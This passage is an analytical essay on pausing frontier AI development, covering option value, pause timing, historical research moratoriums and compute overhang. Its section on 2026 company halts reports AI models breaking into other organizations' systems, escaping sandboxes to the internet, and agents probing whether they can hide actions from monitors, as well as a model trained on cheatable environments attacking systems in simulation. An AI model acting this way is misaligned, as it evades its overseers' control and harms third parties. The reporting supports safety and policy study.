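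Research during a pause can make a system safer, and it can also reveal how safe the system already is. Bostrom separates these effects in a model in which the dangerous system already exists but nobody has released it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage. The system's initial chance of causing a catastrophe is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

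A single pass-or-fail test barely distinguishes a system with a 10% risk, which passes nine times out of ten, from one with a 20% risk, which passes eight times out of ten, although a system with a 95% risk will usually fail. Bostrom found that such tests were still useful. Under the best policy, developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which a pause with a fixed end date doesn't allow. He adds that testing has value only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision, so a company that intends to launch in January whatever the tests show gets no option value from them.

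### Who controls the decision afterwards

Arrow and Fisher's planner is the only person who can develop the land, so if she leaves it wild, it stays wild until she decides otherwise. A company or country that pauses has no such guarantee, because a rival may build the system anyway. Whoever pauses may also be unable to resume. Matthew Barnett warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that governments lift some moratoriums quickly but turn others into permanent bans.

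Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied a problem closer to this one. A government that expects to learn more about climate change has a reason to emit less for now, since it may be unable to remove the pollution later. But it also has a reason to spend less on pollution controls, since it cannot get the money back if climate change turns out to be mild. Both are option-value arguments, and they support opposite policies. The OECD also notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, particularly when people buy equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

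Because either choice could lead to losses, it is hard to say which one is cautious. Narain and colleagues measure how cautious a first choice is by its distance from the choice that leaves the most freedom later. Everyone agrees that for land this means leaving it wild, but people disagree about what it means for frontier AI. Much depends on the kind of pause. A company that delays one training run by six weeks commits itself to very little, while governments that set up a worldwide inspection system and persuade companies to abandon half-built data centers commit themselves to a great deal before they have learned anything.

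The case for waiting also depends on what happens after the company loses control. In the worked example, losing control was worth −100, and waiting was the better choice as long as the probability of that was below 28%. If the rival's system were certain to be unsafe, at −300, the limit would fall to about 13%. If the rival were just as careful as the company that paused, it would be taking the same gamble, worth 20, that the company could have taken a year earlier, and the limit would rise to 83%. A company can therefore accept a much higher chance of being overtaken by a rival it trusts than by one it does not.

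## Whether to pause early or keep the ability to pause later

The ability to pause is an option, and people who expect a pause to be necessary at some point still have to decide when to use it. A country may find it harder to pause in two years, when the models are more dangerous, if it has already paused this year, but also if it has never tried pausing.

### What an early pause could use up

Bostrom thinks a frontrunner that uses its lead over rivals to pause risks fewer bad side effects than a government that imposes a moratorium, because the company's pause needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But if the company uses some of its lead to pause early, it has less left for a later pause.

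Political support may run out too. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. Even a failed call for a pause could weaken support, because its supporters lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. The 2023 open letter is a weak test of this. Companies did not pause and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about pacing AI. The earlier failure evidently did not discredit the idea among them, though the arrival of much stronger models may have offset any loss of credibility.

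An early pause can also make the next one easier. Officials and auditors get practice, governments have to set up the institutions they will need, and supporters of a later pause can point to a precedent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country can pause for only six months in total. Safety research during a pause now would cut the eventual risk of catastrophe by 3% a month, while the same work on the stronger models of two years from now would cut it by 8% a month. A six-month pause now would reduce the risk by 17%, and the same pause in two years would reduce it by 39%. Waiting is therefore better only if the later pause has more than about a 42% chance of happening.

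### Bostrom's case for waiting

Bostrom expects researchers to learn the most per month once developers have a system they could launch. Until then, researchers study weaker models without knowing which algorithms the final system will use. Afterwards, they can run the real system in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Because researchers will have solved the easier problems by then, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

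In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to pause for a few months or years once the system is ready. If decision-makers can also choose how quickly to reach that stage, they often do best to hurry. In one scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends hurrying partly because he counts only people who are already alive, some of whom will die while they wait.

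Bostrom's models also assume that AI can wipe people out only when someone launches it. He does consider that systems just short of that stage might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. But AI Futures Project worries that, even earlier, a model helping with AI research inside a company might sabotage that research or train the next model to serve its own aims. A pause that began only when the final system was ready would come too late to prevent that.

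Someone must also be able to stop at the crucial moment. Bostrom thinks company leaders and policymakers may have more control over whether to pause at that stage than over how soon it arrives, because the timing depends largely on how hard the system is to build and on investment driven by competition. But competition might be fiercest when several developers are about to finish. He accepts that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither would have much room to pause alone. He suggests that the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centers are idle. They would struggle to do that at short notice unless methods for inspecting data centers had already been developed.

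### Preparing without pausing

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid restricting AI much for now and instead build up their ability to regulate it. They start from the possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what dangers AI will bring, but Winter and Bullock think governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military uses. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years, so governments that wait for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

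They want companies to publish their safety policies and to report more sensitive information to governments in confidence. They also want independent auditors, more government testing of models, and legal protection for employees who report serious risks. They expect such measures to burden companies very little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, that by their account would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Governments could also pass rules that take effect only after a specified event, so that a restriction is ready before anyone needs it.

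Winter and Bullock oppose stricter rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change course once they have chosen a way to regulate. One of their examples is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed another bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

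They say that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation, because even a small chance of improving such a large transition would justify it. This argument is more convincing for money than for political capital, because legislators who have just passed a law on reporting may feel that they have dealt with AI for now.

Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes" is similar, though he is more willing to use them. The decisions he wants people to make at each level of capability would mean little if nobody had a way to stop. Winter and Bullock reject a treaty against frontier development, on its merits and because they see no realistic chance of one soon. But they argue that people who want such a treaty should also support preparation.

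Preparation might not be finished in time. AI Futures Project is most concerned with the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. If the earliest estimate is right, institutions that take years to build will not be ready.

### The case for starting early

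AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow development aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onward. It also gives reasons to start sooner. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or companies may pass more dangerous milestones before the government agrees that this one has arrived.

Its security argument is a reason to doubt that an early pause must use up the lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign state. If they race ahead, China may steal very capable models soon after the companies build them. If they slow down while improving their security, they will have less worth stealing in the meantime and may have a larger lead when it matters most. If they slow down without improving their security, they give up part of their lead and their models remain just as easy to steal.

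AI Futures Project admits that early restraint may add time at the wrong stage. If companies had to limit capability research to a fixed share of their compute, most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when moving too quickly is more dangerous and models can help more with safety research.

The group's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive restraint today, partly because they expect the Automated Coder at different times. Some think starting now would be clearly good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. They all agree that governments should immediately try a moderate version to learn how to run a stricter one. They especially want a trial that requires companies to spend 5% to 20% of their compute on published safety research, because people still need to work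 out how much companies should have to publish. The group considers this better preparation than setting up inspection methods without enforcing anything.

A trial could change the odds of a later pause in the invented example. Suppose the later pause has a 40% chance, so waiting and pausing now each cut the expected risk by about 16% or 17%. If a two-month pause now raised that chance to 60% and left four months for later, the two pauses together would cut the expected risk by about 22%. If the trial instead convinced people that pauses were pointless and the chance fell to 20%, the cut would be only 11%. A small safety requirement is less likely than a full halt to cause such a reaction, since companies could keep training models, but it would also teach officials less about how to enforce a halt.

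### A model of early and late restraint

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one laboratory that divides a growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model begins at the Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Early" therefore means soon after the Automated Coder, not today. As the laboratory's models improve, they speed up its capability research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger from every later model:

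monthly danger = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger.

The inputs to Gan's model are judgments rather than measurements. AI Futures Project had suggested, as an example, that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which good regulation might reduce to 40%. Gan adopts these figures and adds other assumptions, such as that the laboratory normally spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. He then works out how productive safety research would have to be for a year's pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Because the model assumes that pauses work, it cannot be evidence that they do, and it is more useful for showing what the best date for a pause depends on.

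A month's pause reduces total danger by roughly

(knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still

At the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nearly all the danger still lies ahead, three quarters of it in the last three months, and the current model is fairly harmless. Later, there is less danger left to prevent, and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. From about month 16, a pause adds more danger than it removes.

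Under the basic assumptions, a 12-month pause works best if it begins immediately. If the laboratory moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Gan also tests Bostrom's expectation that stronger models will make safety research more productive. Even if productivity triples over the period, an immediate start remains best. If half of what researchers learn also stops being useful as models advance, the best start moves to about month nine, but waiting until then only lowers the risk to 27%, from 30% with an immediate start.

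Gan then compares six rules across ten versions of the safety technology. The versions differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and whether danger continues after the period ends. He adjusts five of the rules so that they delay no milestone by more than a year, and the sixth causes no delay. The table shows how much each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, in the versions where it does worst and best.

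| Rule | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 15-point fall | 71-point fall |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety research | 21-point fall | 68-point fall |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 6-point fall | 17-point fall |
| More compute for safety research, taken from customers, with no delay | 7-point fall | 44-point fall |
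| Cap on monthly danger | 24-point rise | 74-point fall |
| Only older models may help with capability research | 12-point rise | 36-point fall |

Rules that move compute into safety research early reduce the risk most consistently. The last two rules in the table slow the laboratory mainly near the end, when each extra month is spent with a very dangerous model. Gan finds that a late slowdown helps if safety research becomes more productive as capability or compute grows. It also helps if the danger continues after the period ends, because knowledge gained late can still reduce that danger.

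Gan's pause rules differ in how much safety research they support as well as in timing, and he gives each pause its best starting date in every version. In his main scenario, a pause that moves compute into safety research cuts the risk by 55 points, while one that gives all the compute to customers cuts it by 12. Part of the smaller reduction comes from his assumption that the laboratory restarts with more compute and gets through the dangerous stages faster. What a laboratory does during a pause may therefore matter more than when the pause begins. If safety research achieved nothing, even the minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model.

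The model also leaves out politics. In it, the regulator commits to a rule in advance and the laboratory obeys, so a planned pause always happens and an early pause never discredits a later one. If the model's assumptions are roughly right, they favor putting much more compute into safety research soon after the Automated Coder arrives, without waiting for a nearly finished system. They do not settle whether to pause before the Automated Coder arrives, and the members of AI Futures Project disagree about that.

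## Whether temporary halts in research end as planned

Most calculations about pausing assume that the pause ends on time. In Gan's model, for instance, the laboratory resumes work as soon as its 12 months are up. Critics such as Matthew Barnett doubt that governments would end a pause on schedule. Scientists, officials and AI companies have all halted research that they meant to resume. Some of these halts ended within weeks, and others went on for years.

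### Biologists and dangerous experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. Berg's group could not enforce the request. They wanted the halt to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

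That meeting took place at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, and it ended the moratorium after seven months. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger, but they ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. For riskier experiments that were allowed, researchers could use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the dangers came to look smaller.

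Berg and his colleagues had good reason to end the halt, since many of them wanted to do this kind of research. They could also end it themselves, because its only basis was their own request.

Scientists had less control over the halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council stopped the riskier experiments there for three months, then extended the halt for another three while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, and the council did so by ordinance in February 1977. The halt lasted seven months instead of the planned three.

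A halt in flu research that was planned to last 60 days lasted a year. About 40 researchers announced it in January 2012, after two groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers stopped certain experiments to give governments time to consider whether such work should continue. They ended the halt in January 2013, but those who worked in the United States or with American money still had to wait for the US government to settle its rules.

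In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It intended to lift the halt once it had adopted a policy on such work, and the NIH exempted some projects in the meantime. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, but the health department did not adopt a policy and lift the halt until December 2017. About half of the 38-month halt came after the board had finished its work. Under the new policy, a panel reviewed risky proposals before the department could fund them.

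Only officials could end this halt, whatever researchers wanted, and the officials seem to have lost little by taking their time. Lifting the halt also did not settle the matter. In May 2025 President Trump stopped federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, again until officials had written a new policy.

### A ban without an exit

In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturb people on the ground. The FAA did not present the ban as temporary and set no end date. The ban is still a useful comparison because it shows what can happen when a restriction does not specify the conditions for ending it. It limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer that found a way to fly faster than sound without a loud boom would still have needed special permission from the FAA.

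In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard. By then an American company, Boom Supersonic, wanted to build a new supersonic airliner, and its test aircraft had broken the sound barrier that January without an audible boom on the ground. No American manufacturer was pursuing a supersonic airliner in 1973. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's in 1971, and the ban still allowed the British and French Concorde to cross the Atlantic.

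People who lived under the flight paths may have been glad of the ban for all 52 years, so its length does not prove that it was a mistake. But a government that wanted to ban only loud aircraft could have set a noise limit from the start, and manufacturers would then have known how quiet their aircraft had to be.

### What AI companies halted in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work after their models broke into other organizations' computers. Anthropic then postponed a training run in November. Each company made its own decisions to halt or postpone work, and the table shows what happened in each case.

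| What stopped | Planned exit | Actual length | What replaced the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Safer training environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks | Training under stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment and tested safeguards | Until 28 August | The run itself, under new safety and security requirements |
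| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | Additional safeguards | 11 days, until 1 October | Training without internet access |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Better containment and monitoring | Over by 31 August | Evaluations with automatic blocking and new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Real-time monitoring, and human review for some | Several weeks for most; some still paused on 31 August | Training with automatic blocking |
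| Anthropic's pretraining of its next frontier model | January, if the company is satisfied by then | Unfinished in early December | Not yet known |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then considered each job separately. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these measures, along with the two-week pause and the hold on OpenAI's largest run. During the hold, OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check the models' behavior and its own safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

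The first round of halts had no single end date because each job resumed when it met the new standards. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to more secure environments.

The work also resumed under new conditions. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute for the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. At 20%, the same chips would do about a sixth less of that work.

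The August requirements did not prevent another escape. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said that it had contained the incident, and it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. (NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, which fits poorly with an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.)

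During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from the monitors. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training.

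OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was easy to lift, but OpenAI chose the conditions for lifting it and judged for itself whether it had met them.

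Anthropic's summer pauses followed a similar course. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It built a program that detects when a model tries to escape from a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers who use unreleased models with weaker safeguards to adopt new practices, such as confirming before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access. Internal and external evaluations had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

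The training environments, the tasks and simulated systems that models practice on during reinforcement learning, took longer. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but a person still had to review some high-risk environments, and others needed an improved version of the blocking program.

Anthropic had already tried stricter conditions for ending a halt that spring. Its engineers were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done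 so by early summer.

These tests were demanding but imperfect. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins. To see how much damage such flaws could do, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. The comparison suggests that the spring freeze did some good, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself.

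Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the postponement of pretraining in November. Amodei said Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The number of fixes does not show how secure the company must be before it starts training, which Anthropic will decide for itself in January. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company is also free to stop them.

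### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone planning it. Developers delay launching a system to make it safer. When the delay ends, they can still think of ways to make it safer, so they delay again, and may keep doing so indefinitely.

Ten one-year delays in a row are justified if each removes more risk than it adds. But the people in charge may not weigh the costs of waiting properly. An official who approves a system that then kills people can expect to be blamed. If she delays it, few people will blame her for the deaths of patients it might have saved, because nobody will know who they were. She therefore has a reason to extend the pause even after ending it would save more lives.

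Repeated renewals can turn a short pause into a long one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pause lasts one year and a committee has an 80% chance of renewing it for one more year each time it expires. The pause would last five years on average, with an 11% chance of lasting more than ten. If the chance of renewal were 95%, the pause would last 20 years on average, with a 60% chance of lasting more than ten.

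Amodei's proposed law would allow something like this on a small scale, because a government agency could considerably extend the law's 60-to-90-day wait, UA.News reports. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself, and will not use a model for capability research for 14 days after it finishes training the model. Amodei suggests that this period may also grow.

In his 2023 essay, Barnett says the moratoriums on recombinant-DNA and gain-of-function research ended fairly quickly. His examples of lasting bans include those on human cloning, heritable genetic changes to embryos, and above-ground nuclear tests. He thinks that campaigning for a general pause makes an indefinite one more likely, and that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one. Governments might need a worldwide authority with very intrusive powers to enforce it.

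Lasting bans on human cloning may be a poor guide to frontier AI, because few companies expected to make money from cloning people. Frontier AI companies have customers, investors and lobbyists who would press governments to end a pause.

In a reply called *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts argued that bans and crushing regulations have stopped progress in single industries while the rest of society kept advancing, and that the same could happen with AI. The supersonic ban fits his description, since the FAA enforced it with ordinary aviation law and other technologies continued to improve.

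Heninger's argument makes a permanent pause less frightening but no less likely. If a government can stop an industry for decades with ordinary regulation, a pause could become permanent more easily than it would if it required the worldwide authority Barnett describes. Frontier AI might be harder to hold back than supersonic airliners, however, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would gradually allow more people to build dangerous systems. Governments would then have to tighten enforcement, as Barnett fears, or the pause would fail. Progress in other industries would also do little to make up for never building superintelligence, at least for anyone who shares Bostrom's hopes for it.

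### What helped halts to end

The flu researchers and the Cambridge council both set end dates for their halts, and both halts ran past them. But an end date did force someone to decide whether to continue. The FAA's ban had no end date, so it could stay in force for decades without anyone having to defend it again.

Exit tests worked best when the people in charge could carry them out themselves. Berg's group needed a meeting and an agreed set of precautions, both within the scientists' power. Ending the gain-of-function pause required a new federal policy, which the government adopted 19 months after receiving its experts' advice.

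The halts that ended soonest were called by people who wanted to resume the work, as Berg's group and both AI companies did. By November, Anthropic had an especially strong reason to resume, since it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Its new shareholders presumably expect it to keep releasing better models.

The same motive can lead a company to restart too soon. A company that loses money every week it waits is more likely to end a pause too early than to extend it forever. OpenAI's largest run had resumed at most about a month before the September escape led to a wider halt. The escape does not prove that the restart was premature, since OpenAI detected and contained it, and some flaws may appear only when training resumes. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.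 Thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if it could not.

These cases are not enough to estimate how often temporary halts become permanent. They are famous or recent examples, and the AI pauses come from only two companies in a single year. A list of such examples would miss short halts that nobody wrote about and halts that lasted so long that people came to call them bans. Estimating a rate would require a list of halts made when they began, before anyone knew how they would end. Limited scope may also help explain the quick endings, because most of the AI companies' halts covered only part of their work.

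Government proposals for an AI pause resemble the gain-of-function case more than a company's pause. Under Manheim's plan or AI Futures Project's simplest draft, the pause could not end until officials agreed on a policy for a technology that people deeply disagree about. Frontier companies would put much more pressure on officials to decide quickly than a few virus laboratories could, so officials seem unlikely to neglect the decision for years. But a disaster that turned the public against AI could outweigh that pressure.

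Legislators can also decide in advance what happens if they fail to agree. If a pause expires after a year unless they renew it, deadlock will let training resume even if the models are still dangerous, whereas a pause that lasts until they repeal it could continue after it has served its purpose. People who support a pause because it is easy to lift have a reason to prefer one that expires automatically. But if they also think that restarting too soon could kill everyone, they may not want training to resume just because legislators couldn't agree.

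## Hardware overhang: computing power that builds up during a pause

When a pause ends, companies may have a large hardware overhang, meaning compute that the pause kept them from using for frontier training. Astral Codex Ten describes the worry that a six-month pause would not slow hardware progress at all, so companies would make six months of gains in one jump afterwards.

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, suggests measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. An overhang of one order of magnitude would let a company do a training run ten times as large as its last one before the pause. He points out that the overhang matters only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it.

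After a three-year pause, a company would have no more chips than if nobody had paused, and it might well have fewer. But it would have skipped the medium-sized training runs in between, so its next run could be a much bigger step up from its last one.

### Where the extra compute comes from

A company's first training run after a pause can be larger than its last one before the pause for three reasons. Chips have improved, so the same money buys more computation. More chips exist, because chipmakers kept selling them and owners kept most of the old ones. The company may also be willing to spend more on a single run, perhaps because its products now earn more.

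Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company spent $1 billion on its last training run before the pause. If chips do three times as much computation per dollar when the pause ends, and the company spends $4 billion, it can do a run 12 times as large, provided enough chips are available. The world's stock of chips limits how much computing power the company can buy, but the 12 should not also be multiplied by the growth in that stock, which, measured in computing power, already includes the improvement in chips.

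### How much compute would build up

If available compute doubles every *d* months, a pause of *m* months multiplies it by

2^(*m*/*d*)

If compute doubles every six months, it would double six times during a three-year pause, leaving 64 times as much for the first training run afterwards. This multiple depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be 512 if compute doubled every four months, and only eight if it doubled every year.

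Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the actual rates from company disclosures, building permits and satellite images. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and, for the largest data center, *AI data centers*. The last column shows what each rate would produce if it continued for three years.

| What is growing | Recent growth | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
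| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year | 3.3 |
| Electrical power of the largest data center | Doubles every 10 months | 12 |
| AI compute sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | 16 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | Doubles every 7 months | 35 |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5 times a year | 43 |
| Compute used in a frontier training run | 5 times a year | 125 |

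*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year since 2020. The bottom of that range is equivalent to doubling every six months, which produces the familiar 64-fold increase over three years.

But training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If yearly sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock would be about 17 times as large after three years. A training run 125 times as large would then need about seven times the previous share of the world's chips, or have to run for longer.

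Leading developers could do this to some extent. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies held a fifth of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, the two would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's.

Growth in chip sales may also be slowing. Quarterly sales of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5 times a year since. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

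If a three-year pause had no effect on investment, a multiple of 15 to 35 seems more realistic than 64 or 125, unless the company could take over chips that others were using. Little compute builds up during a short pause, even at the fastest growth rate in the table, five times a year. At that rate, a six-month pause would allow a run 2.2 times as large, and Anthropic's six-week delay would allow one about 1.2 times as large.

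### Whether companies would keep buying chips

All these multiples depend on people continuing to build data centers while nobody can train a frontier model. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which accounts for a factor of 3.5 in the total of about 5.2 (3.5 × 1.49). A pause could remove a company's reason to spend more every year, though engineers could still design better chips.

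Frontier training accounts for a smaller share of chip demand than people might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five leading American developers that total about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is a little under 40% of the around 16 million that were probably operating worldwide by then. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or did unrelated work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media users.

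The leading developers also use many of their own chips to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free users accounted for up to another 7%, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%.

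If the other three developers fall between OpenAI and Anthropic, frontier research and training used roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even a complete halt to that work would leave most chips in use. Halting only large training runs would free even fewer chips, because in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

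Companies might well use the chips that a pause freed from training to serve customers. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand consistently exceeds the compute available. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar after paying for the compute that served customers. A company that could not train new models would still have good reason to buy chips to run its existing ones.

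Companies buy chips for the demand they expect in a year or two, which they predict partly because they expect better models. Stein-Perlman lists several ways AI progress leads to further progress. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, and the promise of even better models attracts investors. A pause would weaken both effects. Some customers would keep finding new uses for existing models, but others may be paying now mainly to be ready for the next model.

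The builders also have little spare cash. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. They will therefore depend more on lenders and investors, who could lose confidence quickly if governments ruled out new frontier models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

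Existing contracts would delay any fall in construction. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would owe the money even if it didn't use the compute. These contracts give suppliers a reason to finish what they have started, but only while they believe Anthropic can pay.

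Most of the chips that arrived in the first year of a pause would come from decisions companies made before it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If a pause began tomorrow, Meta might still finish its Hyperion site. Meta expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of today's largest data center.

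A fall in chip sales would shrink the overhang without eliminating it. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them that year. The table shows how large that stock would become over three years if no chips wore out.

| Yearly sales of AI compute | Stock after three years |
|---|---|
| Grow by 2.5 times a year | 17 times as large |
| Stay at the 2025 level | 3 times as large |
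| Halve every year | 1.6 times as large |
| Stop at once | No change |

The first row is the critics' scenario, and the third would mean a severe slump for the chip industry. The outcome probably depends on how long people expect the pause to last. A pause that everyone knows will end in a year may encourage companies to stockpile chips so that they can start training the day it ends. They have much less reason to keep buying if nobody knows whether the pause will ever end.

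### What could reduce the build-up

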